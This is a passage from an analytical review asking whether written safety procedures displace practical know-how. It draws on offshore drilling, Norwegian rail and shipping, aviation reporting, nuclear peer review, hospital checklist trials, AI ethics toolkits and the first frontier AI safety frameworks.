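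Hopkins noted in the journal version, *Management walk-arounds*, that some companies write a yearly number of site visits into senior managers' performance agreements. He objected that visitors too often think of safety as slips, trips and falls, and overlook the hazards that could blow up the rig. A company can therefore turn the sensible practice of talking to front-line workers into a target, and meet it without learning anything about the well. The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work for a day, and the executives had come partly to congratulate the crew.

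Injuries are easy to count, and minor ones are common enough to show a trend. But workers fall on stairs for different reasons than wells blow out, so a company can reduce injuries without reducing its risk of a major accident. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, found that companies had often tracked injury rates while virtually overlooking their barriers against major releases (Insurance Journal, 2012). It recommended tracking other measures, such as whether crews checked critical equipment on time. EHS Today's *CSB* connected these findings with the board's investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people.

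This resembles the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which people neglect work that nobody measures. It would count as displacement only if the companies had watched their wells more carefully before they began counting injuries, and these accounts contain no evidence of that. It looks more like a gap in what the companies measured. Commercial pressure is another possible explanation, since the well was weeks behind schedule and far over budget. Despite new rules, the board still found a culture of minimal compliance offshore six years after the accident, according to ISHN's *CSB* (2016).

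### Railway and seafaring knowledge in Norway

Accident inquiries start from a disaster and work backwards, which makes ignored warnings look decisive. Researchers who study ordinary work can avoid some of this bias. In *When safety science meets the practitioners* (2014), Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen asked whether general safety management pushes aside people's knowledge of particular railways and ships. They wrote a history of Norwegian railway safety from documents and interviews, and compared it with recent fieldwork in shipping.

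Norwegian State Railways had long organised safety around its traffic rules, which were complicated and had developed from experience since 1854. Staff gained status by mastering them, and the head of the safety office reported directly to the managing director. New legislation required companies to set up internal controls for health, safety and the environment. In response, the railway appointed a director for all three areas in 1993 and moved the head of the safety office two levels down. A new regulator, whose first two directors came from safety work in the petroleum industry, audited management systems instead of setting detailed requirements.

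The head of the safety office warned senior managers in two meetings in 1995, and again in memos in 1996 and 1997, that the Røros line had no automatic train control, which stops a train if the driver fails to brake for a red signal. The managers did not act, and on 4 January 2000 two trains collided on the line at Åsta, killing 19 people. Almklov and colleagues thought it conceivable that he would have had more success in his old position. The public commission that investigated the collision drew almost the opposite lesson, blaming the railway for failing to adopt the safety management that comparable industries had used for years. Both may be right, since a company can demote the people who know its hazards before its new system can identify those hazards.

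Of these cases, this one comes closest to displacement. The safety head had direct access to the managing director before 1993, and the move to formal safety management ended it. But the state also disrupted lines of authority when it split up the railway in 1996 to open it to competition. Nobody can know whether a managing director who heard the warnings personally would have paid for the equipment. The older system also relied heavily on written rules, so the change was partly from one kind of written procedure to another.

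The practical knowledge was still in use when the rail administration began revising its traffic rules in 2000. The project group first tried to derive new rules from a general analysis of risk. They did not trust the result, so they returned to the existing rules and their own knowledge of railways, and used risk analysis to look for problems. The new methods helped in other work, where some risk analyses led managers to change the layout of new stations or to clarify people's responsibilities before a reorganisation.

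For shipping, the researchers drew on about 80 interviews with seafarers and 300 hours of observation on cargo ships. The ISM Code, a set of international rules, requires every ship to have a safety management system and undergo regular audits. The same rules covered oil tankers and small coastal sand carriers with crews of fewer than five. The master of one passenger vessel had worked with a consultant to keep his manual short. He remembered starting with about 43 pages, but by the time of the interview he could not say how long it had become. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, a seafarer complained that lists had replaced "good seamanship". Some consultancies both certified ships' safety systems and sold companies help developing them.

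Almklov and colleagues analysed only the interviews that dealt most directly with their question, so their findings do not show how common these complaints were. They said that practical knowledge had lost status and influence but had not necessarily gone out of use, because crews still needed it to sail safely. They did not assess the overall effect on safety. A captain quoted in Størkersen's (2018) doctoral thesis on safety regulation doubted that the paperwork had any benefit, because ships ran aground as often as before. If he was right, it had not made the ships more dangerous either.

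### Why safety paperwork accumulates

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and finds two opposing models. In the top-down model, experts work out the safe way to do a job, and managers impose it and treat any departure as a violation to suppress. In the bottom-up model, rules are local and changing, and much of a worker's skill is in adapting them to circumstances. Novices may need the fixed steps of the top-down model, while experienced staff can be harmed by following a rule that does not fit the situation.

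When managers treat every departure from a rule as a violation, staff have a reason to hide their workarounds. Skilled practice then continues out of sight, and managers lose the information they need to improve the rule. Hale and Borys's companion article, *Working to rule or working safely?*, proposed a system for managing rules that draws on both models and centres on regular monitoring and adaptation. This is close to what Adler and Borys meant by enabling rules. Hale and Borys's two articles review other people's research and do not test the proposed system.

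Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied a type of law that closely resembles the frontier frameworks. Under management-based regulation, a company writes its own safety plan and the regulator checks that it has one and follows it. They interviewed people in the Australian mining industry and found that commitment at head office often failed to reach individual mines. Where workers distrusted management, they complied only superficially with the new system. Because the distrust often had deeper causes than the paperwork, this is better evidence of decoupling than of displacement. It also suggests that a sincere chief executive can publish a good policy and still have little effect on the people meant to carry it out.

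*Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work*, by the safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan (2019), gives the most direct theory of wasted effort. It distinguishes "safety work", which is what people do in the name of safety, from whatever prevents harm in operations. A weekly safety meeting, for example, is safety work whether or not it reduces accidents, and companies seldom check whether it does. Such work may continue anyway because it reassures people inside the company or satisfies regulators and clients.

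With colleagues, Rae and Provan had called the useless part "safety clutter" in a 2018 article of that name. They described three ways it builds up:

- Staff record the same information in several places.
- Managers apply a precaution everywhere because it was useful somewhere.
- A procedure spells out details that competent people do not need.

Adding a safety rule is easy and looks responsible, but anyone who removes one risks being blamed for the next accident. Clutter therefore tends to accumulate even when nobody believes in it. The article explains how clutter could displace unwritten practice by using up skilled staff's time and patience, but it doesn't measure how much of that practice a company loses.

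Safety research in general lacks measurement. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020) argues that the field has stagnated for lack of empirical progress, with theorists fighting one another in keynotes and editorials. It calls for researchers to study work as people actually do it and to focus less on accidents. None of the studies above compared similar groups with and without a written system, though some later hospital trials of checklists did.

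### Airlines and nuclear plants

Commercial flying is probably the most thoroughly codified dangerous activity in ordinary life, and also one of the safest. American aviation combined its checklists and procedures with a way to report problems the procedures missed. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

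The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. This changed the consequences of filing a report much more than it changed the paperwork. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. By 2020 the system had received well over a million reports.

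It is hard to say how many lives the system has saved, because engines, simulators and ground-proximity warnings also improved. It does show that a formal channel can preserve informal warnings by giving people a safe way to pass on what they notice. But strong procedures do not protect an industry from commercial pressure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing suppressed safety work on a new flight-control system before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The company had argued to regulators that a related system already worked on a military tanker, but it did not explain important differences between the two systems to pilots.

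US nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI frameworks, because the companies built part of the safety system themselves. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. They feared that another accident at any plant would threaten the whole industry, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The institute's teams, which include people on loan from other plants, watch operators and maintenance crews at work as well as reading records. They grade each plant, and the institute shares the grades with the heads of the other companies. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs.

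The inspectors could therefore judge things that a conventional auditor would miss, such as whether operators with orderly logs were actually alert. Federal regulators ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in 1987 after finding operators asleep in the control room. The institute, which had repeatedly criticised the plant, then pressed the company's board, and senior executives left. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply across the industry during the 1980s, although federal regulators were also tightening their own rules.

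Peer review also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant's owner had postponed inspections that would have interrupted production. Still, neither airlines nor nuclear plants offer good evidence that written procedures displaced unwritten practice. In both industries, people outside the chain of command wanted to hear about problems that were not on a form and knew enough about the work to understand them. The head of the Norwegian railway's safety office was also such a person, but being outside the chain of command made him easier to ignore.

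### Stable machines and frequent feedback

Airlines and nuclear operators also had technology that changed slowly, so they could use an improved procedure for years on much the same equipment, and they soon learned from minor incidents whether it worked. By contrast, NASA declared the space shuttle operational after four test flights, but Vaughan considered it experimental throughout its life because every mission produced anomalies.

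A short run of safe flights is weak evidence that the risk is low. The space shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had carried a 2% chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. Even at 10% per flight, it would have been about 8%. The record was therefore compatible with risks that no airline would accept. An airline industry with a 2% risk per flight would discover it within hours, because it operates thousands of flights a day.

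An AI developer is closer to the shuttle programme. It replaces its models every few months, and the catastrophes its framework addresses have not happened, so it cannot check its thresholds against them. It may take the safe release of one model as evidence that the next will be safe, as NASA did with shuttle flights that returned safely despite O-ring damage.

Kroll and colleagues dispute the idea that AI is too new for older lessons to apply. They argue that technology companies already have the preconditions of disaster, including constant rush, a culture of "no bad news" and weak internal controls. They also describe some auditing and documentation of AI models as rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. Their evidence comes mainly from past disasters, and they reject the focus on hypothetical future AI that underlies much of the frontier frameworks. But they are right that many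 of the lessons concern people rather than machines. A summary cut to two pages will lose the doubts of the people who did the work, whether the subject is a rocket joint or a language model. Employees in any industry are more likely to admit a mistake if they won't be fired for it.

Feedback is a harder problem for AI developers. They see small failures every day, and they saw some larger ones in the agent incidents of summer 2026. They could collect reports of odd behaviour much as NASA collects reports from pilots. But aviation investigators have studied enough crashes to know which small errors tend to come before a large one, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI models. A developer could record thousands of minor failures and still be tracking the wrong ones, as the companies behind the Deepwater Horizon were with their seven years of good injury figures.

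## Checklists in hospitals, 2006 to 2014

Hospitals treat enough patients for researchers to count infections and deaths before and after staff adopt a checklist, and sometimes to compare hospitals with and without one. Nobody can make such a comparison for an air crash or an oil-rig explosion, because the events cannot be rerun under a different safety system. Some of the hospital studies found large falls in deaths, others found no detectable change, and researchers still disagree about why the results differ.

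### Catheter infections in Michigan

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids. It can also let in bacteria that infect the blood. In 2004, intensive care units across Michigan began a programme called Keystone to prevent these infections. It included a checklist of five practices that research already supported. Staff had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, and use full sterile barriers such as gowns and drapes. They also had to insert the line under the collarbone where possible and remove any line the patient no longer needed.

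Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*, collected data from 103 units covering 375,757 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. Using a statistical model, they estimated an overall reduction of 66%, with the data reasonably compatible with reductions of 50% to 77% (the 95% confidence interval).

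The study had no comparison group, and the units reported their own infections, but later research suggests much of the effect was real. In 2012, Marsteller, Sexton and colleagues reported a randomised trial of the programme in 45 American intensive care units outside Michigan. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days in units that began at once, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in units that were assigned to start later. The first group started with a higher infection rate and so had more room to improve, but the second group also reached low rates after it joined.

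Press reports treated Keystone as proof that "simple checklists" could make patients safe, according to Nichols in *Reality Check for Checklists*. Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, including Pronovost, who had led the programme, objected in *Reality check for checklists* (2009) that Keystone had been a complex effort to change how hospitals worked. In a passage quoted in Running Hospital's *Checklists ain't all* (2010), they called the emphasis on checklists a distraction from how hospitals really make care safer. Hospitals also had to measure results, report them to staff and improve their culture.

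*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) described what else the programme involved. Hospital executives signed letters of commitment. Units submitted infection rates every month and saw how they compared with other units. Staff met every six months at workshops of up to 500 people, where they heard about Josie King, an eighteen-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. Each unit wrote its own checklist around the five practices, which gave staff some of the flexibility that Adler and Borys associated with enabling rules.

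A nurse watched each insertion and was supposed to stop any doctor who skipped a step. By custom, it was rude for a nurse to correct a doctor during a procedure, and some nurses said they did not want their "heads bitten off". The programme's leaders told nurses to phone them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse ever phoned, but some found the threat very effective. Here a written list strengthened informal warnings instead of displacing them, because a nurse who spoke up could point to a step with strong evidence behind it.

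This explanation is plausible, but nobody had observed the units systematically while the programme ran. Two of the five authors had helped run it, and the group worked from their recollections, the original plans and social theory. They could not measure how much each part of the programme contributed.

### The attempt to repeat it in England

In 2009, a government agency began a version in England, called Matching Michigan, in more than 200 intensive care units. Units joined in four groups at different times, so evaluators could compare those already in the programme with those still waiting. In adult units, infections fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days.

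But each new group started with about the infection rate that the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients had picked up before entering intensive care, which the programme did not address, fell in parallel. Much of the decline would therefore probably have happened anyway. English hospitals had faced years of government pressure over infections, and most of the recommended steps had been official policy since 2007.

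The evaluation may have underestimated the programme, because units waiting to join could read its materials online and start early. The infection counts were also uncertain. In a check of 17 units, some took about eight times as many blood samples per patient-day as others, and a unit that takes fewer samples will find fewer infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections.

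Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues tried to explain the disappointing result in *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013). They spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, two of which had not joined the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Of the 17 in the programme, one had transformed its practice, five had strengthened work they were already doing, and 11 had changed little.

Hygiene during insertions was mostly very good, including in the two units outside the programme. Yet only eight of the 17 participating units realised that staff were supposed to use the checklist during an insertion and not as an audit form afterwards, and only two consistently used it during insertions. Many units had evidently learned the practices in other ways and could follow them without a checklist.

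In units where practice was poor, the programme often failed to change who could challenge whom. One junior doctor described inserting lines with gloves as the only protective clothing because a senior doctor insisted on it. In the transformed unit, by contrast, senior doctors had nurses watch them insert lines and encouraged the nurses to interrupt.

In one interview, a senior nurse came close to describing displacement, recalling that hospital executives emailed staff to ask why they had not submitted their infection data. "So you go back to just tick boxing," the nurse said, adding that there was now "a complete lack of interest" in line insertion. But this is a single remark, and the researchers visited each unit too briefly to tell whether interest had declined. They attributed the programme's weak effect mainly to how the agency had designed it and to staff resentment of earlier government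 campaigns. One of the researchers had been the programme's senior clinical lead, so he had some reason to defend the practices themselves.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a checklist for surgery in 2008. The surgical team pauses to check some of its 19 items before the anaesthetic, others before the first incision and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and discuss what might go wrong.

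*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The study compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients with a complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

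The study had no comparison group, and hospital staff knew that researchers were collecting data on them. Even Pronovost was sceptical of such a large effect. Respectful Insolence's *Surgical checklists as a strategy to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) quotes him suggesting that staff at these hospitals already believed in the project. Enthusiastic hospitals may improve in several ways at once, and a before-and-after study counts all of the improvement as the checklist's effect.

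A study in Ontario tested surgical checklists at hospitals that had not volunteered. From July 2010, the provincial government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and most adopted one within a short period. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals. The study was far larger than earlier surgical checklist studies, with 109,341 patients before adoption and 106,360 after. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* gives the same figures.

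After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives in Ontario, but that interval excludes anything like the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals. Ontario's figures included day surgery, where few patients die, so its hospitals probably had less room to improve.

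Reviews of other studies have not settled the matter. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* (2011) found limited evidence that checklists worked in acute hospitals. Five years later, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* covered 25 studies. In one American study, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections across all types of surgery barely changed, from 3.13% to 2.96%. The fall after bowel surgery could be due to chance, since researchers who examine many kinds of operation will sometimes see one improve even if nothing has changed.

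### Ticked boxes and completed steps

In an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, wrote that the most likely explanation for its result was that surgical teams had not really used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals had reported very high compliance, but observers elsewhere have found that such reports can be badly wrong.

Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed 142 operations at an American children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision section of the checklist every time. The observers never saw a team complete the whole section, and on average teams performed four of the 13 items. In England, Pickering, Robertson and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations at five hospitals. Teams attempted the pause before incision in 87% of them but communicated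 all the required information in only 55% of those pauses. They attempted the final pause in 9% of operations.

Surgical staff have given understandable reasons for skipping checklist items. In a British survey described in Boing Boing's *Hospital checklists work really well — except when they're not used* (2019), some reported that colleagues mocked people who followed the list and told them to get on with it. Others said that some items did not apply to the operation, or that the list wasted time. This is mostly decoupling, in which the formal procedure is separated from what staff actually do, so a manager can learn very little from a tick about whether the team stopped to think.

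If incomplete use explains the weak results, patients should do better when teams complete the list. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) studied 25,513 surgical patients at a Dutch hospital. When staff fully completed the checklist, the odds of death were less than half what they had been before its introduction. Partly completed checklists brought no clear benefit. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, also linked use of the list to fewer deaths, though not to significantly fewer wound infections. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports a similar association in heart surgery.

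These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit. A team has time to complete the checklist for a routine operation but may skip it when a patient is bleeding heavily. A patient who dies on the operating table never reaches the final pause. Deaths can therefore be more common among patients with incomplete checklists even if the checklist has no effect on survival.

### Later randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides which patients or hospitals get the checklist. Three large trials published after the Ontario study reached different results. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the surgical checklist to different specialties in random order at two Norwegian hospitals. Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues (2016) tested a daily checklist, along with daily goals and reminders to doctors, in Brazilian intensive care units. Semrau, Hirschhorn and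 colleagues (2017) tested a WHO childbirth checklist in northern India, where coaches visited birth attendants to help them use it.

| Trial | Size | Effect on practice | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 4,475 operations | Checklist introduced with staff training | Complications in 11.5% of operations with the checklist, 19.9% without |
| Brazil | 118 intensive care units, 6,761 patients | Less heavy sedation and less use of urinary catheters, among other changes | Deaths 32.9% with the programme, 34.8% without; no significant difference |
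| India | 120 birth facilities, about 157,000 births | After two months, attendants performed 73% of essential practices with the programme, 42% without | Deaths or severe maternal complications in 15.1% of births with the programme, 15.3% without |

The Norwegian result is hard to attribute to a background trend, although it comes from only two hospitals. It suggests that a surgical checklist can prevent many complications when staff are trained and use it properly. In the Indian trial, birth attendants changed their practice but mothers and babies did no better, so incomplete use cannot explain every disappointing result. Remaining gaps in the attendants' practice may have contributed, as may shortages of skills and equipment that a checklist could not supply.

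The explanations for the differing results are compatible. The social changes that accompanied the checklist seem to have mattered a great deal in Michigan, while hospitals in England were already improving. Incomplete use of the checklist probably explains part of the Ontario result, but nobody observed enough operations there to say how much.

### Teamwork before and after

Most of these studies counted infections and deaths, which are weak evidence of whether staff had become less alert to problems not on the list. Several researchers did measure teamwork.

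Lingard, Regehr and colleagues (2008) watched 172 operations in Canada, half of them before surgical teams began holding a short briefing guided by a checklist. They counted communication failures, such as giving information too late or leaving out a person who needed it. The average fell from 3.95 failures per operation to 1.31. This evidence is useful because observers recorded what people did, not their opinions, but the observers knew which teams had held a briefing.

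Changes measured by questionnaire were smaller. Haynes and colleagues (2011) surveyed staff about teamwork and safety at the hospitals in the WHO study. The average score rose from 3.91 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, and complications fell most at the hospitals where attitudes improved most. With only eight hospitals, that pattern could easily have other causes. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2013) compared staff who had started using the checklist with staff who had not, and concluded that it had a rather limited effect on safety culture. In the Brazilian trial, staff in units with the programme rated teamwork and safety more highly, but these were two of 20 secondary outcomes and the researchers did not correct for testing so many.

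Whyte, Lingard and colleagues (2008), however, described briefings that hid gaps in people's knowledge, interrupted useful conversation or reinforced divisions between professions, in *Paradoxical effects of interprofessional briefings on OR team performance*. Russ, Rout and colleagues (2013) reviewed 20 studies and concluded that checklists generally improved teamwork and communication in operating rooms, but warned that they could harm teams that used them badly or did not believe in them. The interrupted conversations are a small, direct example of written procedure displacing unwritten practice, but the measured effects on teamwork were neutral or good on average.

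The Ontario results also count against serious displacement. If checklists had made surgical teams much less vigilant and brought little benefit, deaths should have risen, and the data make a large rise unlikely. The hospital trials show that a list may achieve little without the training, feedback and authority to speak up that accompanied it in Michigan, but they do not show that the list destroyed any of these. In Ontario, though, a checklist could have prevented some deaths while distracting staff from other dangers, leaving the total about the same. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many problems staff noticed without prompting from the list before and after a hospital adopted it, such as a patient who worried a nurse even though all the readings looked normal.

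## AI ethics checklists and the first frontier frameworks, 2018 to 2025

Technology companies borrowed the checklist from medicine while hospital researchers were still arguing about how well it worked. In 2018, Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil published a checklist for people who build products from data, inspired partly by the surgeon Atul Gawande's writing on medical checklists. Companies, universities and government departments produced others, mostly to prevent everyday harms such as a hiring tool that favours some ethnic groups. The frontier frameworks, which began in 2023, deal with catastrophes, but like the checklists they are meant to make staff who are under pressure to release a product stop and check it first. Researchers' interviews with people who do AI ethics work give some idea of what a written process changes.

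### Fairness work without a checklist

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes fairness work before staff had a checklist. The researchers recruited 48 engineers, designers, product managers and other staff from 12 technology companies, mainly through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. They held 14 interviews about how people dealt with unfairness in their products, then ran 27 workshops in which participants marked up a draft checklist. In the later workshops, participants also responded to storyboards showing how a team might use it.

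Many participants had no formal process. One data scientist said an engineer would occasionally spot something that looked unfair, talk it over with colleagues and find a fix. Others said problems came to light because colleagues sat near each other or met in the hallway. This informal practice resembles the work of the researcher with the odd transcripts, and it depended on a few people who cared. One participant felt like "the annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that speaking up would harm their careers. Another said teams short of time first dropped whatever was not an official process.

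Commercial pressure was therefore weakening this unwritten practice before anyone introduced a checklist, and any later decline could have had the same cause.

Many participants thought a checklist would help. They wanted something like the "big red button" in software security, which would let anyone stop a release without being labelled a troublemaker. One said this had happened with accessibility for disabled users, where teams that once released products despite known problems now held them back. The nurses in Michigan's intensive care units had gained similar protection from their checklist.

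But participants had also seen security checklists give people false confidence, and they expected teams to game any numerical target. Madaio and colleagues therefore wrote items to start a discussion. In one item, they ask a team to "scrutinize" its plans for possible harms to different groups and to weigh those harms against the expected benefits, but they set no pass mark. The item is close to what Adler and Borys called an enabling rule, because it relies on the team's judgement and each team can adapt it.

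Some participants wanted more measurement. A product manager suggested that a vice-president could review a quarterly list rating each manager's fairness work green, yellow or red. Another said it was hard to justify spending time on fairness work because it did not improve any of the metrics the company used to judge their team. Staff could see that a score would encourage gaming, but they doubted that their managers would support work that wasn't scored.

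These were opinions about a checklist that nobody in the study had yet used on a real product. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later paper by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examined how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own work, because general-purpose lists can be too vague to use. Adapting a checklist requires some of the judgement that critics fear it will replace.

### Practice before and after a toolkit

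A fairness toolkit is software that measures how differently a model treats groups of people and can adjust the model to reduce the difference. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) came close to an experiment on how these toolkits affect people's thinking. They interviewed 30 practitioners with two to 15 years of machine learning experience. Those who did not know the toolkits worked through developing a model, took a tutorial on one of two toolkits, and then did a second task. The researchers compared each person's approach before and after the tutorial, and compared this group with practitioners who already used a toolkit.

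The toolkits made participants more aware of statistical unfairness and more likely to use methods for reducing it. They did not change how much participants considered harms that the software does not measure, such as a system with a harmful purpose or training data that invades people's privacy. Balayn and colleagues also found that toolkits could encourage a "checkbox culture", in which people used the measurements without considering their limits. One such limit is that a model can be equally accurate for two groups while treating both unjustifiably.

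The study found no overall drop in the number of these other harms that participants raised after the tutorial. If the toolkits had displaced wider thinking, that number should have fallen. The result looks more like a gap in coverage, because the toolkits didn't include those harms and people who had overlooked them continued to do so. The researchers also found that participants' training, personal background and employers' incentives affected how they used the tools.

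An interview of about two hours can't show what happens when a company requires the same tool for years. The participants were also volunteers, many of whom wanted to learn about the subject, so they may have been unusually thoughtful. Balayn and colleagues mention more worrying findings from earlier research, that practitioners often redefined their model's task to fit an existing tool. Michael Power might have seen this as measurement colonising the work. Redefining the task matters more than skipping a question because practitioners who do it may no longer see what the tool leaves out.

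*Harmful Impacts of ML*, a later article also based on interviews with 30 developers, found no common standard in what they worried about or how they responded. This makes displacement harder to detect, because practice will change when a less careful developer replaces a careful one on a team, even if the rules stay the same.

The tools also reflect their designers' ideas about who should do ethics work. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, collected 57 possible AI ethics toolkits and analysed 27 in detail. Many included advice to involve affected communities and colleagues outside engineering, but they mostly offered technical methods for individual engineers, and few included guidance on how to deal with power inside a company.

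An engineer could follow such a toolkit carefully, find a serious problem and still not know how to persuade a manager to delay the launch. Wong and colleagues studied documents rather than teams, so they could not tell how often users worked this out. Those who did would be using unwritten knowledge that the toolkit depended on but did not supply.

### Employees responsible for ethics

Some technology companies employed people specifically to turn AI ethics principles into practice. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed such employees for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*. They found that policies, daily practice and results were decoupled, and described three obstacles:

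- Product launches took priority over ethics.
- Companies rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethics was hard to measure.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships and made it harder to find people with relevant knowledge.

Employees who raised problems took a personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised groups. A company can also lose tacit knowledge when staff change teams, even if nobody leaves. Someone who knows which engineer will take a worry seriously has to start again when that engineer moves.

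The second obstacle resembles the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, except that the measured work that took people's attention was product work, while the safety rules took little time because few people had to follow them. These interviews therefore support two rival explanations to displacement, decoupling and loss through commercial pressure. They don't rule out displacement at a company that enforces its rules strictly, as AI developers say they do with their frontier frameworks.

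### The first frontier frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. More capable models would require stronger security and safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not provide them in time. It left the fourth level undefined but promised to define it before training a model at the third. As part of its preparations for the third level, the company also planned a procedure for reporting breaches of the policy. This first framework therefore made room for dissent, but mainly through reports of broken rules.

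OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a "Beta" version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it would rate models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and release only those that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The process of recommendation, decision and board review resembled the one in the 2025 version. OpenAI also planned drills to practise its response to emergencies.

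Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that, in the Beta version, OpenAI described its list of risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream to look for new ones. They found no comparable commitment in the later version. Removing the commitment was not displacement as defined here, because the commitment was itself written, and its removal does not show whether staff stopped looking for new risks.

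Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The first version, which the company called exploratory, was short. It defined "Critical Capability Levels" and security measures, but included little about who would make decisions or how staff could disagree. The second version named three internal councils that would be involved in decisions. The third replaced their names with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", according to Stelling and colleagues. Employees may still know which council to approach, but outsiders cannot learn that from the framework.

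Governments then helped to spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before a summit in France the following February. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce below those thresholds. They also agreed to assign responsibilities and provide enough resources for the work. The commitments did not include protecting employees who raised concerns or describing how staff should handle a danger that no threshold covered. More companies joined later. Twelve had published frameworks by the time of Stelling and colleagues' assessment, but six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

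### Scoring a safety culture from its description

Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, using 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%, if it covered the subject to the highest possible standard. One researcher first scored most of the criteria and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

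Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers took this as a sign that companies could already make stronger commitments, but warned that a practice that works at one company might not work at another.

Three criteria concerned culture. "Tone from the top" covered leaders' commitment to managing risk, "risk culture" covered staff awareness, and "speak-up culture" covered ways to report concerns. The table compares eight developers' scores on these criteria with their scores for "risk treatment", which covers safeguards and monitoring.

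| Developer | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture overall | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | 41% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | 5% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% | 14% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | 27% |
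| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 20% |

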